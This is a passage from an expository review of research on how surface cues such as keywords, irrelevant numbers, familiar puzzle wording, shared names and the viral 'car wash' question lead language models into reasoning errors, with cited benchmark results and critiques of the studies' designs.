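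In an older, more direct kind of test, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025, *Pitfalls of Scale*) told 18 models to give a well-known constant or unit a new value, such as π = 100, and then asked questions that depended on it. A model that still answers that the first digit of π is 3 has "anchored" on the old value. In the hardest version, the researchers replaced each of 15 constants with an unrelated one, such as π with Planck's constant, and asked multi-step questions. The smallest Llama 3 model anchored on 3 of the 15 questions, the middle one on 5 and the largest on 8. When the largest model had to choose from a list of answers, it anchored on 14. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help.

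Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less flexibly, but some of their questions make that hard to accept. One of the harder π questions asks for the surface area of the Earth, which stays the same whatever value anyone assigns to π, so a model that gives the real figure may have understood the question sensibly. This explanation is less plausible for a simpler question such as "What is π multiplied by 3?" On these simpler questions, with each constant set to an unrealistic value such as π = −10, the largest Llama never anchored when it wrote its own answer. The models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

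*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by describing an entire invented world. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world to work out the rules behind everyday observations and use them to make predictions. In one world, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so F = mv replaces the usual F = ma. Claude and GPT-5.5 worked out suitable rules every time, but Gemini brought back F = ma in four of its five attempts. In the 45 numerical predictions that followed, no model got the direction of a change right but calculated its size with the ordinary F = ma ratio.

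In a harder world, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. The models almost always predicted correctly whether something would rise or fall, but they often used the ordinary laws of physics to calculate by how much. None of the 15 attempts passed, though Zhang counts an attempt as failed if even one prediction is wrong. The unfamiliar rule also affects motion, heat, rotation and orbits at once, so a model has to set aside many more familiar relations than in the first world, where only one law changes.

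## When do words such as "less" or "discount" lead to the wrong arithmetic?

Butter costs 65 cents a stick at one shop, which is 2 cents less than at the shop next door. How much do four sticks cost next door? The word "less" suggests subtraction, which gives 63 cents a stick and 252 cents in total. But butter costs more next door, 67 cents a stick, so the right answer is 4 × 67 = 268 cents. The keyword itself suggests the wrong operation here, whereas in the physics tests a condition changed while the keywords stayed the same.

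Psychologists have long used problems like this to study how people do arithmetic. Hegarty et al. (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, propose that unsuccessful solvers base their plan on the numbers and keywords in the text, a strategy they call direct translation. Successful solvers base theirs on a model of the situation, in this case two shops with different prices. People make more errors and take longer when the keyword suggests the wrong operation than when it suggests the right one.

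Children can learn to choose an operation from a keyword because this usually works. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a child who adds up all the numbers whenever a problem contains "in total". Children may do arithmetic even when a problem makes no sense. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1980 study that told pupils there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. In the first two grades, 78% of the pupils calculated an age from the two numbers.

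### Operation words in language models

Early collections of word problems made direct translation easy for computers too. Strohmaier and colleagues report that models correctly answered 60% to 80% of the problems in two such collections even after researchers deleted the question. In 2021, those researchers responded with SVAMP, a set of varied and harder versions of simple problems. GPT-3, a large model of that period, solved 66% of them.

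*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) divides problem solving into understanding the text, planning a solution and carrying it out. The models showed biases also seen in children in the first two steps, but not in the calculation. This fits the butter problem, where a solver who misreads "less" can still multiply correctly.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, reports that models often treated the word "discount" as a signal to multiply, whatever the context. Multiplying is right for a discount of 20% but wrong for a discount of $5. The paper describes wrong answers but doesn't measure how often the word caused them. To find out, one could replace "a discount of $5" with "$5 off" and see whether the error disappears.

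Newer models rarely fail on ordinary word problems. Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each. Of these, 213 were standard problems, which need only simple arithmetic with the given numbers. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of mid-2025, solved all 213 every time. GPT-5 scored 98.0% on a sample from GSM8K, a popular collection of multi-step school problems, and 92.4% on a sample from SVAMP.

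Flaws in the test partly explain the lower SVAMP scores. Of the 100 problems in the sample, nine had no sensible answer and 17 had an unrealistic setting. Since o3 made no mistakes on standard problems, all its SVAMP errors came from these 26. GPT-5 did worse on classic trick problems, scoring 80.0%. In one of these, the task is to work out how many one-metre planks Steve can cut from four 2.5-metre planks. Dividing the total length by one metre gives ten, but the half-metre leftovers are too short to use, so the answer is eight.

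A model that scores perfectly on standard problems could still choose the wrong operation when "less" is misleading, because keywords in standard problems usually suggest the right one. A perfect score does make it unlikely, however, that current models depend on keywords as heavily as early models did.

### Numbers that the problem does not need

Direct translation can also fail because a problem contains too many numbers. Shi and colleagues (2023) made a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to school problems. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Jessica is therefore 24. The problem also compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, which isn't needed to work out Jessica's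 age now.

Yang and colleagues consider such distractors too easy to ignore because they bring in a new person or topic. In one of their own problems, Albert eats two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each, and the text adds that a medium pizza has 12. The answer is still 48 slices, but the extra number looks like part of the sum.

GSM-Symbolic includes a set of problems, called NoOp ("no operation"), with distractors of this more plausible kind. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a later rerun of the tests, GPT-4o's accuracy in the original paper fell from 94.9% to 63.0% with such distractors.

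The kiwi problem combines a number that isn't needed, five, with the words "but" and "smaller", which may suggest subtraction. A version in which five kiwis were "a bit greener" would help to separate the effect of the number from that of the wording.

Some of these errors also have a more charitable explanation. People who write problems normally mention a number because it matters, so a reader who tries to use it is following a sensible convention. Boguraev and colleagues argue that sensitivity to such conventions can be useful in a model. They had GPT-4o write word problems for equations and then recover the equations from the problems. It recovered the original arrangement 52% of the time and the reversed one only 0.2% of the time, so the wording carried information about how the equation had been written. This explanation doesn't work well for the kiwis, though, because the question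 is only how many there are, and a small kiwi still counts as one.

Irrelevant material still caused errors in more recent models. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on school problems in several languages, among them Twi, Igbo and Yoruba. When the problems had new numbers and irrelevant context, every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points. These losses reflect both changes, so the irrelevant context may account for only part of them. Changing only the names of people or things had less effect.

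Reasoning for longer can make a model less accurate when a question contains distractors. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with extremely simple questions. A typical prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five distracting statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost always right. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of computer code.

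In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, whether or not it was relevant.

DeepSeek R1 seemed to do much worse in a different comparison, in which Gema and colleagues collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as the answers got longer, perhaps because the model wrote more when it was already confused. R1's accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, and OpenAI's o3 was also fairly stable. On GSM8K and GSM-IC, longer reasoning did not hurt any of the models, so the problem depends on the type of distractor as well as the length of the reasoning.

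### Keeping the words and changing the mathematics

A whole problem can also mislead a model if it looks like one the model has seen before. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this with problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that prompt people to give a quick wrong answer. They kept most of the wording but changed the mathematics, and told the models to think step by step.

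In one original problem, the number of people infected with a virus doubles every day and the whole city is infected after six days, so half the city is infected after five. Altered problems of this type use linear growth. If the number of infected people rises by the same amount each day, half the city is infected after three days. A model that answers five has probably reused the method from the original problem.

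In one of the other two sets, problems about adding two prices became problems about two routes that share a stretch of road, which the solver must not count twice. In the other, problems about people working together became problems about people walking together, where the number of people doesn't affect the distance. The table shows the average results for five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

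| Change to the problem | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered problems | Errors that reused the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding prices → routes with a shared stretch | 99.1% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Working together → walking together | 73.3% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Exponential growth → linear growth | 86.8% | 12.5% | 51.4% |

The often-quoted figure of 52.8% applies only to the problems about walking. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 10.0% on the altered problems overall. On average, it treated the altered problem as the original in 82.5% of its wrong answers.

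Some of the altered problems were also harder. Ma and colleagues had five coworkers each answer a fifth of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 14% on the routes, although they found the walking and linear growth problems easier than the originals. Difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for the models' results on those two sets. The models' repeated use of the old method is stronger evidence that familiar wording misled them, as are the answers that matched the standard formula in Ran and colleagues' work. The study lacks a version with the new mathematics in unfamiliar words, which would show whether the models could solve these problems at all.

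In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the method the same and changed the numbers in the virus problems. Average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 53.1% when all three numbers changed, and to 20.9% when letters replaced some of the numbers. They see this as evidence that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the new numbers also made the problems harder. Finding when half the city was infected means going back one doubling, while finding when 1/27 was infected means going back three triplings. The o1-preview model had no significant loss of accuracy with the new numbers, so its failures on the altered mathematics had a different cause.

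### Changing the words and keeping the logic

The opposite test changes words that shouldn't affect the answer. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a token bias if such a change shifts its answers in a predictable direction. One of their tests uses a famous question about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Many people choose the second option, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

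Jiang and colleagues put the Linda question in the prompt as a worked example and then asked a new question of the same kind. In half the prompts, they changed Linda's name to Bob. To compare the two versions, they ignored the questions that a model got right or wrong both times, and counted those it got right only with Linda (n₁₂) or only with Bob (n₂₁). If the name makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. The test statistic is

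z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

Suppose a model got 60 questions right only with Linda and 20 only with Bob. Then z = −40/√80, or about −4.5. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2 or below −2.

With 500 questions, accuracy fell in all the models tested when Linda became Bob. Other changes had similar effects:

- Replacing a celebrity such as Taylor Swift with an unknown "Lauren" raised accuracy, apparently because what the models had learned about the celebrity made the wrong option look plausible.
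- Replacing "all" and "some" with words of the same meaning lowered most models' accuracy on logic puzzles. Llama 3 70B was an exception.
- Attributing the statements in a puzzle to a respected source, such as MIT or Bloomberg, led some models to accept a faulty argument.

A name can also affect which facts a model connects when a question has several steps. But these results don't support the conclusion that the models can't reason, because a familiar name can help a solver recall the right method without being the only way to find it, and z measures how consistent an effect is, not how large.

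Jiang and colleagues also replaced the horses with bunnies in a well-known puzzle about the fewest races needed to find the fastest of 25 horses. Accuracy fell, but their printed version asks for the fastest three horses in one sentence and the top five in another. A model that recalled the usual answer might have been marked correct because it ignored this contradiction, so the puzzle is weak evidence.

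### Does rewording restore accuracy?

If unfamiliar wording causes errors, rewriting questions in familiar wording should fix some of them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this on five small open models in *Syntactic Blind Spots*. For each question a model got wrong, they found one with similar grammar that it got right, and had a language model rewrite the failed question in the form of the correctly answered one.

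In one example, a dragon's fire reaches 1,000 feet. Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far with a magic gemstone. The task is to find how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon using the gemstone. The model first answered 1,200 feet, the length of the throw. After the rewording, it subtracted the reach of the flames and correctly answered 200.

On GSM8K, the rewording raised accuracy by 4.3 to 11.7 points, depending on the model. The models correctly answered between 13% and 32% of the questions they had previously failed. They evidently could solve some of these problems, but it is less clear that the grammar had caused the errors. Williamson and colleagues reworded only the failed questions, so the scores could not go down. Any rewording might have corrected some of the wrong answers, and it might also have made the models fail some questions they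 had answered correctly. A fair comparison would also reword the questions the models got right, and would include rewordings that leave the grammar just as complicated.

Some of the new versions were also simpler in other ways. A question that began with Luke spending time at the beach, for example, became a direct description of his sandcastle. The researchers checked only ten pairs by hand to confirm that the meaning had stayed the same, and the model had answered all ten correctly after the rewording.

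As further evidence, Williamson and colleagues report that the questions models got wrong had higher scores for grammatical complexity. However, most of that score comes from counting the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question, so longer questions score higher, and they often need more steps as well.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Of the three kinds of cue, resemblance to a famous problem currently has the strongest evidence. The report about "discount" has no quantitative evidence, and the effect of irrelevant numbers varies greatly with the model and the test. For famous problems, researchers have compared the same easy question in familiar and unfamiliar wording, a comparison missing from Ma and colleagues' study.

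In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each trivial with small changes. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

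They can't. At each meeting, two colours lose one chameleon each and the third gains two, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to end up maroon, the numbers of purple and yellow must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. The same holds for the other colours, but the differences here are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of three.

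The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned this simple pairing.

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

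For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote the trivial version in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows the results on these 64 puzzles for five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
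|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. The logic was the same, so this is good evidence that the resemblance itself caused errors. The resemblance didn't cause all of them, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed a third of the trivial puzzles in the new setting. The gain for o3 was only about three puzzles, and o3 did no worse on these trivial versions than on the originals, so the effect may have become small in the strongest models of 2025.

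*ReverseMath* (2026) provides more recent evidence from problems reversed so that they no longer ask for the original answer. Some failures occurred on problems that the reversal had made harder, while in others models seemed drawn to the original answer. Added difficulty could not explain many of the failures on problems like those in GSM8K, but it was the main cause on newer collections, which models are less likely to have seen in training. This pattern would be expected if familiarity with the original problem causes the errors that added difficulty does not explain.

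Gema and colleagues found a similar effect with famous paradoxes. For example, they told models that in a room of n people, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often compared the question to the birthday paradox and began the complicated calculation that the paradox needs. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate.

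Adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model focused more on the actual question. The same kind of distractor that lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit questions helped when it hid a more misleading cue.

The birthday question is odd enough that a reader might suspect a typing error and answer the familiar question on purpose. That would be reasonable, though it is scored as a mistake. The chameleon result is harder to explain this way, because nothing about 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons suggests an error, and the models still did better when football fans replaced the chameleons.

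## How do shared words divert multi-hop reasoning?

A multi-hop question can be answered only by joining several facts in the right order. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example: "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The first step, or hop, is to find that the first president was Sam Nujoma, and the second is to find his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba.

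At every hop, the solver must choose which fact to use next, and a surface cue can affect this choice. Someone asked about Judy will look for sentences that mention Judy. This usually works, but a sentence can mention her without helping to answer the question. The famous puzzles misled models because the whole problem looked familiar, but in a multi-hop question, one shared word might be enough to make a model use the wrong sentence.

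### A detour through Judy's mother

Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *First Heuristic Then Rational* with problems about apples. In one, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The question is how many Judy has. Walter has 7, so Judy has 9. Her mother has 2, but that number isn't needed to find the answer.

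Once a model has written that Peggy has 5 apples, its next step can use the sentence about Walter or the one about Judy's mother. The sentence about Judy's mother shares the name "Judy" with the question, but only the one about Walter leads to the answer. To choose correctly, the model has to look ahead to the sentence that links Walter to Judy.

Aoki and colleagues first measured how often shared words divert models on 76 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. They added one distractor to each problem. It was about an unrelated person in the baseline version, and about someone like "James's mother" in the other, where James was the person in the question. They also gave the models four worked examples whose solutions contained only the necessary steps. One of these problems included a sentence about the main character's mother that its solution did not use.

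| Model | Used the distractor (unrelated name) | Used the distractor (name from the question) | Correct answers (unrelated name) | Correct answers (name from the question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4% | 57.9% | 64.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 67.1% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 | 21.1% | 35.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |

All four models used the distractor more often when it shared the question's name, although GPT-4 did so on only 11 more problems. Moving the distractor closer to the start of the text had much less effect, at most 7 points.

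The last two columns show that the unnecessary steps were often harmless. A model can work out how many apples Judy's mother has, ignore the result and still get Judy's number right. PaLM 2 chose more unnecessary steps (57.9%, up from 18.4%), but its accuracy fell by only about 5 points. Accuracy fell sharply only for GPT-3.5, and it rose slightly for Llama 2.

The percentages are also approximate. On GSM8K, the researchers counted a distractor as used if its numbers appeared in the model's steps, and a number can appear there by coincidence. Such coincidences should affect both versions about equally, so they are unlikely to explain the large differences between them.

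The cause of the differences is less certain. The shared name could explain them, but so could the family tie, since a reader might reasonably expect James's mother to matter more than a stranger. A sentence about a shop on James Street would help separate the two explanations because it would share the name without the family tie.

The results were also mixed on artificial problems like the one about the apples. With the shared name, PaLM 2's use of the distractor rose from 10.3% to 42.3% and Llama 2's from 32.6% to 67.7%. But GPT-3.5's fell from 21.0% to 15.0%, and GPT-4 almost never used the distractor in either version.

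### Are early steps more vulnerable?

In their main experiment, Aoki and colleagues tested whether the cue has more influence at some steps than at others. They measured a model's distance from the answer as the smallest number of steps it still needs. In the apple problem, the distance is three at the start and falls to two after a step about Peggy's apples. If the next step is about Judy's mother, the distance stays at two.

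The researchers wrote problems that take five steps to solve, with a tempting distractor for each of the steps they studied. They gave the model the correct steps up to a certain point and recorded what it chose next. If it chose the distractor D times and the right fact C times, the ratio is

r = D / (D + C)

A model that picks at random between the distractor and the right fact would have an r of about 0.5. One that chose the distractor 60 times and the right fact 40 times would have an r of 0.6.

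The further the model was from the answer, the higher r tended to be, and it was usually above 0.5. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can look only a limited number of steps ahead, so they rely on cues such as a shared name when the answer is too far away and choose more sensibly as they get closer.

This explanation is plausible, because each extra step adds a link the model must trace to determine that Walter is relevant and Judy's mother isn't. But every problem had five steps, so a model closer to the answer also had more correct steps in its context. Those steps never used the distractors, and the model may have just continued the pattern. Comparing problems of different lengths after the same number of correct steps could separate the two explanations. The trend also rests on only three points per problem, because the researchers left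 out the first and last steps.

A further test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supports the idea that the cues themselves influenced the models' choices. The test included many more irrelevant statements, so that only one in nine had a cue. When the models chose an irrelevant statement, it had a cue more often than the one time in nine expected by chance.

All four models are old, and GPT-4 was already much less susceptible than PaLM 2 on GSM8K. These percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current models.

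### Right answers without the first hop

Shared words can also help a model reach the right answer without doing the reasoning that a question is supposed to test. Researchers found this in HotpotQA, a set of 113,000 questions that people wrote to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In the usual setup, a model gets ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts it needs.

One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, in 1992. A model is meant to find that his father is Peter Schmeichel, and then that Peter was voted World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer by matching those words, without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, sampled 50 questions that link two articles through a shared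 person or thing, and found this kind of shortcut in 26 of them.

They then removed the shortcut by adding a paragraph that also matches the cue, in which the IFFHS votes someone else World's Best Defender. The correct answer doesn't change, because this person isn't Kasper's father, but the model they tested changed its answer to "defender". Adding such paragraphs across the test questions lowered the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one from 42.3% to 26.7%.

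Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine facts from two of them. It scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The best systems of the time scored about 70.

People could also often answer without one of the hops. Graduate students scored 87 on 200 questions that link two articles when they had all ten paragraphs, and 82 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing.

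In many cases, a solver could identify the answer by its type alone. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve was set up to protect. The animal is the bonobo, once called the pygmy chimpanzee. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a solver can ignore the reserve. When Min and colleagues cut every question down to five words, starting with the question word (here, "What is the former name"), their model still scored 52.

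Min and colleagues also sorted 100 of the linking questions by hand. Only 27 required several hops. Thirty-five could be answered in one hop because the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out, and 26 because part of the question was redundant. The rest were simple one-hop questions or had faulty answers. Questions that compare two things were harder to answer in one hop. When a question clearly needed both facts, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

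A model that skips a hop may be unable to answer the question for that hop when asked it directly. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split HotpotQA questions into single-hop sub-questions. Several leading models of the time failed many of these sub-questions even when they had answered the full question correctly.

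### Making the hops necessary

Min and colleagues replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with more tempting ones, and the single-paragraph model's score fell from 67 to 47. This fix worked only partly, because the score recovered to 60 after they retrained the model on similar paragraphs, even though the model still couldn't combine facts.

Trivedi and colleagues started from the questions instead. They point out that a shortcut becomes more attractive as the number of hops grows. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it completes all k hops with probability

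pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each hop right, independently of the others, it has an 81% chance of getting two hops right but only a 66% chance of getting four right. If it can guess the final answer 70% of the time without the earlier hops, skipping them works better on a four-hop question. A good multi-hop question should therefore make this shortcut succeed less often than working through every hop.

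To build such questions, they joined simple ones in which the answer to the first appears in the second. They removed that answer from the second question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer it. In the Namibian example, removing the answer would leave the question of who succeeded an unnamed person. The resulting dataset, MuSiQue, has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops, and a model that can't combine facts scored 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets. A larger version pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones to help detect models that rely on shortcuts, which should answer both.

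Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, report that larger language models tend to ignore misleading word matches of the kind that Jiang and Bansal used. The models had more trouble when added paragraphs formed a complete but wrong path to an answer.

Bhuiya and colleagues asked GPT-4 who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is Spy Hunter, and GPT-4 correctly answered Adam Dawes. The researchers then added two invented paragraphs, one about Road Blaster, a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Atari, and one crediting its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 changed its answer to Jonathan Fields, although Road Blaster had the wrong developer. Across the models tested, such paragraphs reduced F1 scores by up to 45%, which would take a score of 60 down to 33. People had no difficulty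 finding the right answers.

This is consistent with the apple results, where the name "Judy" often led models to take an unnecessary step but usually didn't change their answers. The invented paragraphs match most of the question and also provide a complete answer, so a model has to notice the one detail that doesn't fit. Models therefore fail partly in checking details, as well as in choosing the next fact.

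Bhuiya and colleagues also tested models from the GPT-4 period, and research seems to have shifted to other topics since then. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 mostly recent papers, including 15 on multi-hop reasoning from 2024 but only one from 2025. It still lists "brittle multi-step inference" among the recurring failures of language models, but this label covers much more than errors caused by shared words. Researchers also still use MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates models on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions, but an overall score doesn't show whether a shared name caused any of the errors.

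### Is shrimp scampi definitely free of plastic?

Another way to prevent word matching is to leave the steps out of the question. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires the same comparison of dates as "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", but the solver has to work out which dates to compare. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected 2,780 yes-or-no questions whose steps are unstated in a dataset called StrategyQA. They rejected more than half of the questions that people wrote because their test models answered them too easily.

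Wang and colleagues' multi-hop example of the benefits of strategy-first prompting is the StrategyQA question "Is shrimp scampi definitely free of plastic?" Under the plain prompt, the model listed shrimp, butter, garlic and lemon, wrote that plastic isn't an ingredient and answered yes. Under the strategy-first prompt, it wrote that the dish usually contains no plastic but that "contamination is possible", and answered no, which is the expected answer.

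Unlike the problem that mentions Judy's mother, this one has no irrelevant statement that shares a word with the question. If a cue misled the model, it was most likely the name of the dish. "Shrimp scampi" suggests a recipe, and checking the ingredients is a sensible way to answer most questions about what a dish contains, but here the plastic comes from the sea. Wang and colleagues blame a cue for the capacitor error but not for this one. They explain that plain chains of thought often focus on details, which leaves the later reasoning incomplete.

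The model may also have neglected what "definitely" requires. A recipe without plastic makes it likely that the dish is free of plastic, but it can't rule out contamination. The model repeated "definitely" in its conclusion, so it hadn't overlooked the word, but it seems to have used "definitely free" to mean "free as far as the recipe shows".

However, neither answer in Wang and colleagues' example mentions microplastics, which the expected answer depends on. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reprints the supporting facts: the dish contains shrimp, shrimp have been found to contain microplastics, and microplastics are plastic. The strategy-first answer even states that there are no known cases of the dish being made with ingredients that contain plastic. It reached the right answer without the intended hop, much as models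 could name the goalkeeper award without finding Kasper's father.

The 2025 paper also includes another wrong answer to the same question, which claims that shrimp scampi usually contains no shrimp and is therefore free of plastic. So "yes" can result from a false premise about the dish as well as from a missing fact or a neglected word. Another example in the paper looks more like the influence of a cue. When asked whether Josh Blue can take part in the Paralympics, a model generated the fact that he is a comedian and answered no. The relevant fact is that he has cerebral palsy, but his name probably cues his profession first.

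The strategy-first prompt for multi-hop questions instructs the model to split the question into simpler ones, answer each and combine the results. This instruction could have helped produce a question about what shrimp contain, but the printed answer doesn't include one. Strategy-first prompting raised StrategyQA scores for most of the models tested, but the higher scores don't explain why the answer about shrimp changed.

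A few variations would narrow down the cause:

- Asking directly whether shrimp can contain microplastics would show whether the model knows the missing fact.
- Replacing "shrimp scampi" with "shrimp" would remove the suggestion of a recipe. If the model then mentioned microplastics, the name of the dish had probably led it away from them.
- Replacing "definitely" with "probably" would test whether the model responds to the standard of certainty. A model that takes the word seriously could reasonably change its answer.

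In the last variation, the word "definitely" may itself be a surface cue. Few things are definitely free of anything, so a model could learn to answer no whenever the word appears and get the shrimp question right without any information about shrimp. To rule this out, researchers would also need questions with "definitely" where the answer is yes, such as whether pure water is definitely free of sugar.

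## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

The shrimp question depended on a fact it left out. A simpler question of this kind spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but most language models answered "walk". IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one answer in which the reason given for walking was that starting the car and finding a spot would take longer.

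In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich required each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. In total, 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were correct. Opper, the company that published the test, sells tools for getting better answers from models, so it has an interest in dramatic failures. But it published the data from every run.

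The reasons given in most of the wrong answers were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

Some of the right answers also rested on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but recommended walking each time.

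People make this mistake too. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten. The short distance probably misled some of the people who answered wrongly. Others may have pressed a button without reading the question, but 57% of the participants would have had to choose at random to account for all the wrong answers.

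The question doesn't say where the car is, and walking would be fine if the car were already at the car wash. Most of the models' answers don't fit this reading, though, because the models argued from distance and fuel and didn't suggest that the car was already there. *The Car Wash Test* points out that an earlier version of the question was even vaguer, because it didn't say why the person was going to the car wash.

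### How distance affects the choice

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of distance in *The Model Says Walk*. They used seven models that anyone can download, which allowed them to read off the probability of each answer. For every prompt, they calculated a decision score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive when "walk" is more probable than "drive" and negative when it is less probable. At a score of 2.3, for example, "walk" is ten times as probable as "drive".

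The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. All seven models' preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. A model that treated the need for the car as a rule would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, and the distance would hardly affect its score. The car-wash curve was lower than the coffee-shop curve, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model.

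The need for the car made driving more probable but didn't determine the answer. The table shows each model's scores at 10 metres and the first distance at which it favoured driving.

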